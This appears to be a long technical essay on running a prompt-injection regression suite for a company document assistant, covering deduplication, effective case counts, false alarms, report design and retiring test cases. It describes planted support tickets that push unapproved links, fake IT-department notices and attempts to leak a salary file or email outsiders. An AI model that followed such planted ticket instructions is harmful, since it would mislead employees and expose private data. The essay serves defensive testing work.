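Word overlap misses paraphrases and translations, and it can flag two similar texts that test different defenses. Suppose two planted tickets differ only in the web address, and the company has approved one of the two sites. The output filter should strip the link to the unapproved site, so that case tests the filter. It lets the approved link through, so the other case depends entirely on the model. Deleting either case would remove a test of one of these defenses. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, built a test set to measure these errors. For each question, they wrote two paraphrases and two questions that used many of the same words but had different answers.

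Embedding similarity compares meaning, so it catches many paraphrases. Tseng and colleagues found similarities of up to 0.98 among AdvBench's requests about political campaigns, compared with a maximum of 0.71 among their own. But a high score doesn't prove that two texts are duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares benchmark questions with training data and reports that a substantial portion, but not all, of the matches above 0.8 were true duplicates. Shared templates also cause false matches. *PHANTOM* (2026) covers two attack methods that hide the harmful request in an image and always use the same written instructions. The written parts of these attacks are nearly 100% similar even when the hidden requests have nothing in common.

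Long documents can cause the same error if the program reads only the beginning. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared only the first 2,000 characters of each text, so two long tickets that differ only in the last line would look identical.

Two attacks can also share a technique without sharing a topic or a sentence. For example, two tickets might both pose as notices from the IT department, one about refunds and the other about passwords and written in German. If each case lists the techniques it uses, a program can calculate the Jaccard similarity of the lists. The usefulness of this comparison depends on the labels, because a broad one like "impersonation" could group attacks that different defenses stop.

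Finally, the team can look for cases that always pass or fail together, even if their texts differ. Uzunoğlu and colleagues treat two questions as similar if a model assigns similar probabilities to their possible answers. Many hosted models don't reveal those probabilities, so a red team would usually need a lot of past results instead. Two unrelated attacks that each succeed in 5% of runs still get the same result about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), because both usually fail. The useful runs are those in which at least one succeeded. Even in those runs, the results of unrelated cases can change together for a shared reason, such as an index rebuild that drops every planted ticket.

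The exact hash can run automatically on every new case. For everything else, the program can list the closest existing cases and leave the decision to a person, who can ask whether one fix would repair both the new case and the existing one. Checking new attacks only against the team's own corpus may not be enough. The novelty measure in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also compares them with patterns from public benchmarks and known attack families.

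### How many cases a corpus is worth

Duplicates make an ASR less certain than the number of cases suggests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, use a formula for the effective number of cases:

effective number = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw)

w is the list of case weights, and R is a table of the similarity between each pair of cases, with 1 on the diagonal because each case is identical to itself. The denominator is calculated by multiplying each entry in R by the weights of its two cases and adding up the results.

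For example, a suite might have ten cases, each with a weight of 1. Six have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the other four have a similarity of 0 to every other case. The numerator is 10², or 100. The denominator has ten entries of 1 (each case paired with itself) and 30 entries of 0.9 (six cases, each paired with five others), which add up to 37. The ten cases therefore count as 100 / 37, or about 2.7, unrelated cases.

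The result is lower than the number of different ideas in the ten cases, which is five, because the formula measures how much independent evidence goes into the average, and 60% of this average comes from one idea. A large group of duplicates therefore lowers the result more than you might expect from its size. If AdvBench's 24 bomb requests always got the same result as one another and the other 496 were unrelated, the whole set would provide as much evidence as 520² / (24² + 496), or about 252, independent requests.

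Timm and colleagues used the formula to estimate what an attacker would spend to find a working attack, so applying it to a regression corpus extends its original use. Their weights reflect each attack's chance of passing their tests, and their similarities are the Jaccard overlap between the attacks' techniques. For a corpus, the formula gives the right margin of error only if the similarities match the correlations between the cases' results, and neither similar wording nor a shared technique guarantees that they do.

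Small similarities between unrelated cases can also make the result far too low. With 400 equally weighted cases and an average similarity of 0.1 between them, the formula gives 400² / (400 + 400 × 399 × 0.1), or about 10. Timm and colleagues ignore any technique that every attack has in common, which removes some of this similarity. A team that uses embeddings could treat every similarity below its duplicate threshold as zero.

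### Deleting, grouping or down-weighting

The ten cases above show how the options differ. Down-weighting gives each of the six similar cases a weight of 1/6, so that together they count as one:

| Treatment of the six similar cases | Effective number | ASR if all six succeed | ASR if one of the six succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all six at full weight | 2.7 | 60% | 10% |
| Delete five | 5.0 | 20% | 0% or 20% |
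| Group them, counting any success as one | About 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Down-weight each to 1/6 | 5.1 | 20% | 3.3% |

(The last two columns assume that the four unrelated attacks fail.)

Deleting duplicates is simple and saves money on every run, but it makes the result depend on which copy the team keeps. Zhou and colleagues found that a request can be safe in one wording and unsafe in another, so the team might delete the copy that would have caught a regression.

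Grouping duplicates keeps every wording, but larger groups fail more often, just as a case does with more attempts. Adding a seventh wording to a group could raise ASR even if the assistant hasn't changed.

Down-weighting avoids both problems and is probably the best choice for the headline ASR. Engineers should still see every failed case, unweighted, in the list of regressions. Exact copies aren't useful in this way, so the team can delete them.

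Jin and colleagues tried down-weighting on their 200 questions, which form 162 groups when near-duplicates are grouped together. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of non-compliance rose from 23.0% to 28.4%. It failed to comply with 46 questions, and 46 / 162 is 28.4%, so each of the 46 must have been in a group of its own. The model complied with all 48 questions that had near-duplicates, which had lowered its non-compliance rate. Duplication shifted this average by more than five points, although Jin and colleagues write that it doesn't shift the averages "in expectation". The twelve models stayed in the same order.

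They also estimate that treating the 200 questions as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.11, or √(200 / 162). This factor could be too low for the unweighted average, because the largest groups contain 12, 9 and 7 questions. If questions in the same group always got the same result, the effective number of questions would be about 82 and the factor would be 1.56. The effective number is 162 when each group is counted only once.

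Removing similar items doesn't always change a score much. Uzunoğlu and colleagues pruned several ordinary benchmarks and found substantial shifts in accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable. (They pruned more heavily where performance was uneven, which may explain some of the difference.)

Any of these treatments raises the comparability version, but none requires a new run. If the team has the result of every case, it can recalculate March's ASR with the new weights in a few seconds.

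When the team merges two cases, the surviving case should list the deleted ID, its fault and the incident it came from. Otherwise someone will probably add the same case again after the next similar incident. (Retiring a case because it's no longer useful is a separate decision.)

### The fixed core and the growing part

A team that adds cases every week also needs some that stay the same. It can set aside a fixed core of perhaps 200 cases, spread across channels and faults, with no more than one or two from each group of near-duplicates. The core has its own comparability version, and anyone who edits its texts, criteria or weights raises that version number. New cases go into the rest of the suite, outside the core.

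The team should report ASR separately for the core and the growing part, for example as 5.5% (11 of 200) and 12.0% (36 of 300). The core shows the trend. Month-to-month changes in the growing part's overall ASR mean little, but its individual failures are often the most urgent because they come from the newest attacks.

Eventually the core also becomes less useful, as developers fix the faults it covers and its ASR approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating a fresh test set by rerunning their pipeline with newer models and attacks. Models tested on the same edition of the set can be compared fairly because they all get the same prompts, but scores from different editions aren't directly comparable.

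As with a new judge, the team can link the two versions by running both once on the same release. Suppose it replaces its core in September:

| Release | Old core | New core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | 6.0% | |
| September | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| December | | 6.0% |

ASR halved on the old core between June and September, then fell by a quarter on the new one. Without the new core's September result, the chart would rise from 3.0% to 6.0%, and the assistant would seem twice as vulnerable as before.

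To draw a single line, the team can use the September results to convert between the two scales. The new core's ASR was 8/3 times the old one's, so December's 6.0% corresponds to about 2.3% on the old scale. This figure is rough because the ratio is based on only 6 successes in 200 cases on the old core and 16 in 200 on the new one. Two more successes on the old core would have lowered the ratio from 2.7 to 2.0. Repeating both September runs would make the ratio steadier.

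The conversion also assumes that any change in the assistant affects the ASR of both cores equally. That may be wrong if the new core contains more planted documents, because a better access filter would then lower its ASR more than the old core's. The team can check by also running the new core on June's release, if it still can. If the ratio for that release is very different, publishing two overlapping lines is better than publishing one converted line.

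Carrying some cases over also helps. Jin and colleagues keep a fixed subset in their separate bank of 3,773 knowledge questions so they can replace the rest and still place models on the same scale. They have checked this linking only on synthetic data. The document assistant's team could keep 50 of the old core's 200 cases in the new core and compare results on those cases directly, though 50 cases would reveal only large changes.

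## Why engineers stop acting on long, stale test lists

A team that keeps adding cases also gets a longer list of failures to read. July's run of the document assistant had 55 successful attacks. Once the team had traced their causes, the list broke down like this:

| Part of July's list | Failures | Useful next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted tickets that reached the prompt because of the new filter order | 6 | Reduce the exposure |
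| Successes only under July's judge criteria | 8 | Review the criteria |
| Successes on the cases added in July | 15 | Read them as new findings |
| Attacks that also succeeded in June | 15 | Plan a fix |
| Attacks that newly succeeded, apparently by chance | 11 | Run them again |

An engineer who opened one of the 55 at random would have an 11% chance of finding the filter problem. After a few months of lists like this, many engineers would stop opening them.

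### Why people skip a failure

The most familiar reason is false alarms. A case fails although the assistant is no worse than before, because the judge mislabeled a safe answer or because an attack that occasionally works happened to work this time. (An attack like that does reveal a weakness, but not a new one.)

Other failures are real but hard to reproduce. If an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries it three times will get three safe answers 86% of the time, and will probably close the report. It takes 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed again. *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on ordinary software in which researchers reran 107 unreliable tests 4,000 times each, in isolation from other tests, and reproduced the failures of only 57.

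Cases can also stay on the list after the features they test are removed. For example, if the company removes the assistant's option to email an answer to a colleague, the cases that attack this option will either return an error in every run or pass without testing anything. People learn to scroll past the permanent errors and may miss a new one among them.

One fault can produce many failures. The six planted tickets have a single cause, but they look like six problems, and two engineers might each spend a day finding the same filter change.

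Late results are harder to act on. If developers merge 12 changes a day and the suite runs once every five working days, a new failure has 60 possible causes, and whoever made the change responsible is busy with something else. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports that developers at Google also waited, for up to nine hours, to get their test results.

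Finally, a failure may have no owner. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) examines failures that are real and repeatable but unrelated to the change a developer has just submitted, so that developer has little reason to investigate them. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) covers OpenStack, a group of open-source projects that share tests and infrastructure. One newcomer who struggled to get help with failing tests wrote, "I often just ignore it". The researchers contacted 833 developers directly and got only 15 valid responses, so the survey shows that developers sometimes ignore failures but not how often.

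### How false alarms add up

Suppose each case gives a false alarm in 0.5% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that a run of n cases has at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

For 50 cases this is 22%, and for 1,000 cases it is 99%.

Now suppose that one build (a version of the assistant that the team tests) in twenty has a real fault, and that either list would always catch it. Out of 1,000 builds:

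| | 50 cases | 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty builds that fail | 50 | 50 |
| Sound builds that fail because of a false alarm | 211 | 944 |
| Chance that a failing build has a real fault | 19% | 5% |

With the long list, 994 of the 1,000 builds fail. A failure therefore barely raises the probability that a build is faulty above the 5% rate for all builds.

The comparison assumes that the extra 950 cases never find anything new, which is unfair to the long list. If they doubled the number of faults caught, from one build in twenty to one in ten, a failing build would have a 10% chance of containing a real fault, still about half the figure for the short list.

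False alarms may not be independent either. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) reports that unreliable tests often fail in clusters with a shared root cause. If the 1,000 cases formed 50 clusters of 20 that always failed together, the chance of a false alarm would drop back to 22%, but each false alarm would produce 20 failures at once and look much like a serious regression.

The 0.5% rate is probably too low for a system that samples its words at random. When the team repeated an unchanged run of the assistant, about 20 of 400 cases differed, so about ten (2.5%) would look like new failures. At this rate, even the 50-case list gives a false alarm in 72% of runs, and only 7% of failing builds have a real fault. Keeping the list short is not enough when cases are this noisy.

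Changing what counts as an alarm helps much more. If the suite reports results by case instead of one pass or fail for the whole build, the team can rerun only the cases that failed, which for 1,000 cases means about five extra conversations on a sound build. It could then raise an alarm only if the same case fails twice in a row:

| Rule for raising an alarm | 50 cases | 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
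| Any case fails | 19% real | 5% real |
| Any case fails twice in a row | 98% real | 68% real |

These figures assume that a real fault makes the attack succeed every time. If the attack succeeds half the time, the double-failure rule would catch the fault in only a quarter of builds. The rule also doesn't help when a judge mislabels the same kind of answer every time.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when ten or more cases fail. With 1,000 cases, a sound build has five false failures on average, and ten or more in only about 3% of runs. If a real fault breaks 20 cases, 63% of alarms are real. But a fault that breaks a single case would reach the threshold only about 7% of the time. A threshold therefore suits tests of the model's general resistance to attack, but not tests of fixed rules like the one protecting the salary file.

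### What surveys and test logs show

Most of the evidence about ignored failures comes from surveys about flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail even though nobody has changed the code.

Gruber and Fraser (2022), in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, surveyed 335 professional developers and testers, 102 of them at BMW and the rest recruited through an online research service. Just over half encountered flaky failures at least weekly. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), wasted developer time scored 2.44 and wasted computing resources scored 1.91. The BMW group, which used far more automated testing, scored 2.54 for rerunning failures without analyzing them, compared with 1.89 for the others. It was also less likely to rerun passing tests because of a suspected hidden bug. Developers in that group seem to have lost trust in test failures while still trusting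 passes.

Parry and colleagues surveyed 170 people, mostly through social media, and asked whether flaky tests made them more likely to ignore failures that might be genuine. On a scale from 0 to 3, agreement averaged 2.32 among those who saw flaky tests at least monthly and 1.96 among the rest. The first group also reported repairing flaky tests less often. False alarms may make people less responsive to failures, but the causation could also be reversed, since teams that ignore failures will accumulate more flaky tests.

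In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), 88 of 121 developers raised the problem that a flaky test is no longer fully reliable, which can lead people to disregard a real failure. The researchers also asked Mozilla developers to classify flaky tests they had fixed. In 24 of 248 responses, about one in ten, a colleague had labeled the test intermittent, but it turned out to fail permanently.

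*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) reviews research and developers' blog posts. The blog posts contain the same complaint, that a few flaky tests can make people lose confidence in the whole suite. All of this evidence is self-reported, and people annoyed by flaky tests are more likely to answer a survey about them. None of the surveys compared long lists with short ones.

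*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports from Google's test logs that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. A flaky test can also catch a real fault, so these were not necessarily all false alarms, and somebody had to check them. Micco calculates that a typical project with 1,000 tests would have about 15 failing at release, and writes that ignoring legitimate failures in flaky tests is "quite common".

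Memon and colleagues analyzed a month of Google's test results, covering about 5.56 million test targets (a target is one test or a bundle of them). Over 91% passed at least once and never failed. After excluding flaky targets, they found that only 1.23% had caught a breakage or confirmed a fix. (The paper's introduction calls this a share of test runs, but its table counts targets.) Most of a long list may therefore take time to run in a given month without doing either. A month is too short to show that a test is useless, though, particularly one that guards against a rare attack.

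### Warnings overnight and during code review

One piece of evidence comes from Infer, Facebook's tool for static analysis, which means looking for bugs in code without running it. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the company first ran Infer every night on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

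Facebook then ran the same analysis whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, where colleagues read the change before it is added to the main code. Infer posted its warnings as comments in the review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, while the share of false alarms, which the team had estimated at under 20%, stayed the same.

The overnight list failed even though it was short, fairly accurate and already divided among named people. Facebook's developers said they had to drop their current work and recall code they had last thought about long ago, and that the issue often had nothing to do with their past or current work.

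The age of the bugs probably also explains some of the gap, since the overnight run reported old bugs and the review comments reported new ones. Old bugs tend to matter less because testing has already caught the worst. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* calls this the survivor effect. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of issues found in code already in the main codebase. Facebook also didn't assign developers to the two methods at random, so 70 points is too high an estimate for the effect of timing alone.

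In 2006 Google put nightly warnings from a tool called FindBugs on a dashboard. Engineers rarely used it, partly because they had to separate new warnings from old ones. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the rest were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

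Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action, even if the warning is correct. Developers complained roughly once a week about one check on the arguments of a text-formatting function, although the check was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain the problem. Similarly, if the only explanation in a red-team report is that an answer "contains the planted link", an engineer who sees the assistant warning the employee about that link may dismiss the finding. The report should add that the chat window makes the link clickable.

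### Does the comparison hold for red teaming?

No published study seems to have tested whether engineers ignore AI red-team results more often as the test list grows. The claim that they do is based on an analogy with ordinary software.

The closest AI study is *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Seventeen had trouble turning test results into improvements, partly because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval step or the model was at fault. This is good evidence that AI teams leave results unused, but the interviews were about product testing in general, and the interviewees usually needed a diagnosis rather than a shorter test list.

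The analogy with flaky tests is imperfect. In ordinary software, a flaky result usually comes from a defect in the test or the code, which someone can try to fix. The document assistant's answers will keep varying however well the team writes its cases, so false alarms will be more common.

A missed attack may also do far more harm than a missed display bug. If checking an alarm takes two hours and 5% of alarms are real, the team spends 40 hours for each real fault it finds. With the short list, where 19% are real, it spends about ten. Forty hours is a lot of work to find a misaligned button but very little to find a salary leak, so ignoring the long list may be sensible in the first case and a mistake in the second. High stakes make ignored results more harmful, but they may not make engineers more patient with false alarms.

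Facebook handles its security warnings differently for this reason. Its tool Zoncolan looks for security and privacy bugs, and the company accepts more false positives for these than for other bugs. Warnings go to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to comment on the change, and people act on more than 80% of the reports. The article gives no false-positive rate for Zoncolan, so it can't show how many false alarms specialists will tolerate. But sending uncertain security findings to a specialist first seems sensible for a red team too.

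### Incentives and deadlines

Engineers may ignore failures because nobody rewards them for fixing anything before a launch, and the length of the list may hardly matter. Direct evidence for this comes from *Organization Matters*, for which Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. Testing often began only after developers had built the product, when any serious finding meant expensive rework. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

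In another case, red-teamers working on weather-prediction software found that they could pause the sensors linked to the AI system. Managers were furious and told them to stop the attacks. The team had a single, serious finding and had already demonstrated it, so a better report layout would not have helped much.

Incentives also affect ordinary testing. Respondents to Eck and colleagues' survey said that intermittent failures often get lower priority than permanent ones, and that developers need a manager's permission to spend time on them.

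Moving the warnings changed Facebook's fix rate without any reported change in pay or deadlines, which seems to count against the rival explanation. But code review creates its own incentive. At Google, reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones. If Facebook's reviewers did the same, its developers had a reason to fix the new warnings that they didn't have for the overnight list. Time alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Google engineers who set aside a week for bug fixing still left most of the warnings they reviewed unfixed.

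This evidence supports incentives, timing and relevance more strongly than list length as direct reasons why engineers stop acting on test results. Long lists still do harm by adding false alarms and delays. A team that shortens its list but gives nobody time to fix the failures will probably see little improvement.

The document assistant's team could test part of this itself. For two months, it could randomly assign each new problem either to the usual list or to a short report for the person whose change triggered it, then compare how many in each group get fixed. With 30 problems in each group, a gap as large as Facebook's would be obvious, but a difference between fix rates of 50% and 30% could easily be due to chance.

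### What a useful report contains

For July, the top of the report needs only one entry:

```yaml
problem: planted tickets now reach the prompt
change: access filter moved ahead of the search
change_author: retrieval team
owner: retrieval team
severity: high              # an employee could open the site
new_failures: 6             # cases 88, 142, 203, 219, 304, 377
evidence: attack text absent from all 6 prompts with the old filter
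next_step: test a fix on these 6 cases
```

The other 49 failures appear below it as counts, with links to the details. The eight that depend on the new criteria go to the judge's owner, and the 15 from newly added cases go to the people who wrote them. The suite reruns the 11 unexplained failures before anyone has to read them.

The 15 attacks that succeeded in both months need more care. Infer normally reports only new issues, which suits a tool that mostly prevents new bugs. In a red-team suite, the same rule could hide a serious weakness because it's old. Each known failure needs an owner and a date for the next decision, and the report should show how many of these decisions are overdue.

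The program also has to recognize old failures. Infer computes a hash from the bug type and the parts of the error message that don't depend on the bug's location, so moving the code to another line doesn't make the bug look new. A red-team suite can identify a failure by its case ID and outcome, leaving out the judge's explanation because the wording may change every time. It should compare each run with several earlier ones, because a flaky case that failed in May, passed in June and failed again in July would otherwise count as new.

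A red team can find those flaky cases quickly from stored results. Red Hat describes a script that groups old test runs by code version and system configuration, then lists any test whose result varied within a group. The script scanned 4,158 runs in about 42 seconds on a modest laptop. A red team would have to group runs by everything in the run record, including the model and the index snapshot. Showing each case's recent results next to a failure would also help, and the developers surveyed by Gruber and Fraser asked for dashboards like this.

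Grouping by cause is different from grouping near-duplicates, because two unrelated attacks can fail for the same reason. Traces are the best guide to a shared cause, as they were for the six planted tickets, and similar failure histories are weaker evidence. If a group wrongly combines two faults, the team may fix one and miss the other, so it should rerun the whole group after the fix.

A red team can also benefit from recording what people do with each report. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, from Amazon, uses the fix rate to find poor rules, and explains that developers often ignore a rule because it gives too many false alarms or they can't act on its advice. Google has a "Not useful" button on each warning. If the ratio of those clicks to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%, Google disables the analyzer until its author improves it. A red team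 could copy the button, but it shouldn't disable a high-severity case automatically. A case that people keep dismissing may have a bad judge, a confusing message or an owner with no time, and only the first two are reasons to change the case.

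## Retiring cases and deciding which ones run

When people keep dismissing a case, the team can often make it useful again by fixing its judge or rewriting its message. Other cases are no longer worth including in every run, and the team has to decide whether to delete them, archive them or run them less often.

### Grounds for retirement

| Ground | Example | Question to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- |
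| The feature is gone | The assistant can no longer email answers to colleagues | Could the same attack work through another feature? |
| The case is broken | The planted text no longer survives chunking | Can someone repair it? |
| A stronger case covers it | Another ticket uses the same trick and succeeds more often | Has the weaker attack ever succeeded when the stronger one failed? |
| Every recent version resists it | No successes since March | Has anyone changed the defense that it tests? |
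| Developers tuned the assistant to it | The system prompt now describes this exact ticket | Do reworded versions still succeed? |

A broken case usually needs repair, because the fault it was written for can still occur. Broken cases often produce extreme results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, when a current model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. In a red-team suite, an attack may appear to succeed every time because its judge matches a word found in every answer.

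*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a test of coding agents in which each task's grader had to give full marks to a reference solution and zero to the untouched code before release. Similarly, a red team could store one successful attack and one safe answer with each case, and check now and then that the judge still distinguishes them.

Tuning is harder to spot. Suppose a developer reads case 431, the planted link from the June incident, and adds a line to the system prompt about links in refund tickets. The case passes from then on, but a similar attack in a ticket about passwords might still work. If the assistant resists the old ticket but fails on several new wordings, the old case should no longer count toward the headline attack success rate (ASR). It can stay in the suite to check that nobody deletes the line.

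Retiring cases also changes the score. If 26 of 400 attacks succeed and the team retires 50 that never succeed, the attack success rate rises from 6.5% to 7.4% (26 of 350). The team therefore has to raise the comparability version, and it should leave the fixed core out of routine cleanup.

### Cases that always pass

Regression cases normally pass every time. Anthropic recommends that regression tests have a pass rate near 100%, and that tests of new abilities "graduate" into the regression suite once the system handles them well. A test with a perfect score can still reveal a decline, even though it can't measure improvement.

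Case 431 exists because a template lost the markers around outside text. The team restored the markers, so the case will probably pass until someone rewrites the template. If the chance of such a rewrite is 2% each month, the case has a 62% chance of passing for two straight years (0.98²⁴). Those passes wouldn't make the fault less likely to return in the third year.

Choosing cases by how often they have failed would drop this case early. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that selecting software tests by failure frequency is effective but can't identify tests that newly fail.

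The team can check whether a case that always passes still works by removing the defense in a test copy of the assistant. The attack succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on the June version without markers. If it now succeeds in none, either the newer model resists the attack without the defense or the case is broken, and someone should find out which.

### Keeping every attack or pruning

Nakrani argues that every real attack should become a permanent case that runs on every future build. The corpus then preserves the team's knowledge of past attacks, and a defense "can only get better". That last claim is too strong, because a case whose attack text no longer reaches the prompt will always pass without testing the defense.

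A practitioner's essay, *Deleting an Eval Case Is a Decision, Not Cleanup*, describes how pruning tends to happen. Someone notices that the suite takes nine minutes and costs $40 a run, deletes forty old cases that don't seem relevant, and gets a quick approval. The wish to cut is reasonable, because 12 merged changes a day would cost $480 in test runs, and slow tests encourage engineers to merge without looking at the results.

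The essay accepts that a team should remove a case whose expected answer contradicts how the product now works. It objects to removing a case over cost, delay or noise, because these are drawbacks of running the case and have no bearing on whether the fault might return. Deleted cases are also hard to recreate. An engineer can rewrite the test for an ordinary function by reading the function, but can't work out from the code the exact ticket that fooled the assistant in June.

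These are opinions drawn from experience. Neither Nakrani nor the essay gives figures on how many faults the deleted cases would have caught, but researchers have measured this for ordinary software.

### What software projects lose by cutting tests

Test-suite reduction means permanently dropping tests that seem redundant, usually because the remaining tests run the same lines of code. In *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) applied it to past versions of 32 open-source Java projects, then checked whether the smaller suites would have caught the problems in 1,478 later builds that had actually failed.

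In one project, the method kept 334 of 753 tests. One later build failed only one test, which the method had dropped, so the smaller suite would have missed the fault. Another build failed nine tests, only one of which was in the smaller suite. That one was enough to reveal the fault, because all nine failures had the same cause and a one-line change fixed them.

On average the reduced suites kept 52% of the tests. Depending on the algorithm, they contained none of the failing tests in 21% to 26% of failed builds, and lacked at least one in 45% to 52%. The real loss lies somewhere between, since a missing test matters only if no other failing test points to the same fault. A more cautious method kept 61% of the tests and lost every failing test in 10% to 13% of builds. (All these figures leave out builds in which only newly added tests failed.)

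The standard check is to insert small artificial bugs and count how many the smaller suite misses. By that measure the loss averaged only 2.7%, so the developers would have had little warning, because the measure predicted real missed failures poorly. The best predictor, though still unreliable, was the number of past failures the same cut would have missed. A red team can count those from stored results before a large cleanup.

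About 20% of the tests would have caught every regression in the study, but only someone who knew the future could have picked them.

Newer methods of shrinking a test suite still miss many faults. The method in *Temporal Modeling of Change History for Black-Box Test Suite Minimization* (Asif, Siam and Sakib, 2026) keeps the tests that exercise recently changed code. With half the tests, it had a fault detection rate of 75% across 631 versions of 14 projects, compared with 69% for the previous best method of its type.

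Choosing tests afresh for each change seems to work much better than deleting them:

| Study | Approach | Tests run | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | Delete tests that cover the same code | 52% | 21–26% of failed builds missed entirely |
| Asif and colleagues | Keep tests of recently changed code | 50% | 25% of faults |
| Plyusnin and colleagues | Choose tests for each change | 15% | Under 5% of test failures |
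| Jürgens and colleagues | Run only tests affected by the change | 2% of test time | 10% of failed builds |

The third row comes from *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that made test runs 5.9 times faster at the company T-Technologies. The last comes from *Test Impact Analysis* (Jürgens, Pagano and Göb, 2018). Both teams measured their own methods, and the four studies define loss differently, so the exact gaps between their figures don't mean much. But a test skipped for one change still exists, and T-Technologies also runs tests in nightly batches, which can catch what the selection missed.

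None of these studies tested attacks on a language model. A red team can't use lines of code to measure what a case covers, so it would probably be worse at finding redundant cases. It can still choose which cases to run after some changes. Moving the access filter mainly affects cases that use planted documents, while a new model could affect every case.

The evidence therefore supports Nakrani's case for keeping old attacks and the pruners' case for running only some of them each time. If the team cuts cases from the regular runs, it should keep at least one for each known fault. *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025) reports that keeping every requirement covered significantly improved fault detection at a given suite size. Cuts also did less harm in suites that started with more redundancy.

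### A procedure for retiring a case

Suppose an engineer wants to retire case 64, a support ticket disguised as a notice from the IT department. The assistant has resisted it in every monthly run since March.

The engineer first writes one sentence describing what the team would lose by retiring the case. For case 64, the sentence is "We would no longer check every month that the assistant ignores fake IT notices." The case's age is a reason to review it but doesn't describe the loss. The engineer then searches the fault and group fields for other cases that check the same thing. Case 431 depends on the same markers but doesn't imitate the IT department, so it covers only part of the loss.

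Next, the engineer runs the case ten times on the current assistant and ten times on a version from before the fix. If the attack succeeds on the old version and fails on the new one, the case still works and the fix still holds. If the attack fails on both, the case may be broken, and the team should investigate before counting the result as a success. When the old version is no longer available, the team can use a weakened copy of the current assistant instead.

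Someone else then approves or rejects the proposal, preferably someone who would have to respond to the incident if the attack came back. The *Deleting an Eval Case* essay points out that the person who cleans up a suite to save time is usually not the person who would have to respond.

```yaml
case: 64                    # ID stays reserved
status: archived            # was scheduled
proposed: 2026-09-14, prompt team
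reason: no successes in monthly runs since March
given_up: monthly check on tickets posing as IT notices
other_coverage: case 431, same markers, no impersonation
current_version: 0 of 10 attempts succeeded
older_version: 6 of 10      # February, before the fix
approved_by: security on-call lead
run_again: new model or new prompt template
return_if: any attempt succeeds, or case 431 leaves the suite
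```

The record should appear in the same searchable list as the active cases. Git would preserve the deleted text, but the essay argues that a future engineer won't search years of history to find out whether the team once tested for a fault. The engineer will look at the current suite, find nothing, and assume nobody thought of it. The essay compares the record to the "410 Gone" code, which a web server can return instead of "404 Not Found" to show that a page existed and someone removed it on purpose.

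### Blocking, scheduled and archived cases

The team can divide its cases into three groups by when they run. A small blocking set runs on every change and can stop a release. A larger scheduled set runs every month and before each release, and the team calculates the attack success rate (ASR) from its results. The archive runs after major changes, such as a new model, embedding model or prompt template.

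Six cases from the document assistant might go here:

| Case | Group | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A support agent's search never returns the salary file | Blocking | Fixed rule, severe harm |
| The output filter strips links to unapproved sites | Blocking | Fixed rule |
| Case 431, the planted link from the June incident | Blocking | High severity, and the fault has reached employees before |
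| A planted ticket gives the wrong refund period | Scheduled | Succeeds now and then, moderate harm |
| Case 64, the fake IT notice | Archive | Resisted since March, partly covered by case 431 |
| A ticket that makes the assistant email an answer to an outsider | Archive | Feature removed; run it if the feature returns |

Running 500 cases on each of 12 daily changes takes 6,000 conversations a day. A blocking set with 20 fixed rules and 10 high-severity attacks, with each attack attempted ten times, needs at most 120 conversations per change, or 1,440 a day. Some fixed rules need no conversation. For example, the salary check only has to inspect the search results.

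Cases should also move between groups. An attack from a new incident could start in the blocking set and move to the scheduled set after several months without succeeding. If an archived attack succeeds against a new model, it goes straight back into the regular runs.

### One failure or a threshold

A single failure of the salary check can block a release because ordinary code enforces the rule, so there is no normal failure rate to allow for. If the check fails once and then passes, the team still shouldn't dismiss the failure. For example, the filter may break only when two requests arrive together, and an employee could trigger the same bug.

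Applying that standard to the scheduled set would stop every release, because about 26 of its 400 original cases fail even when nobody has changed anything. Nakrani warns that a team whose builds are always failing will eventually disable the suite.

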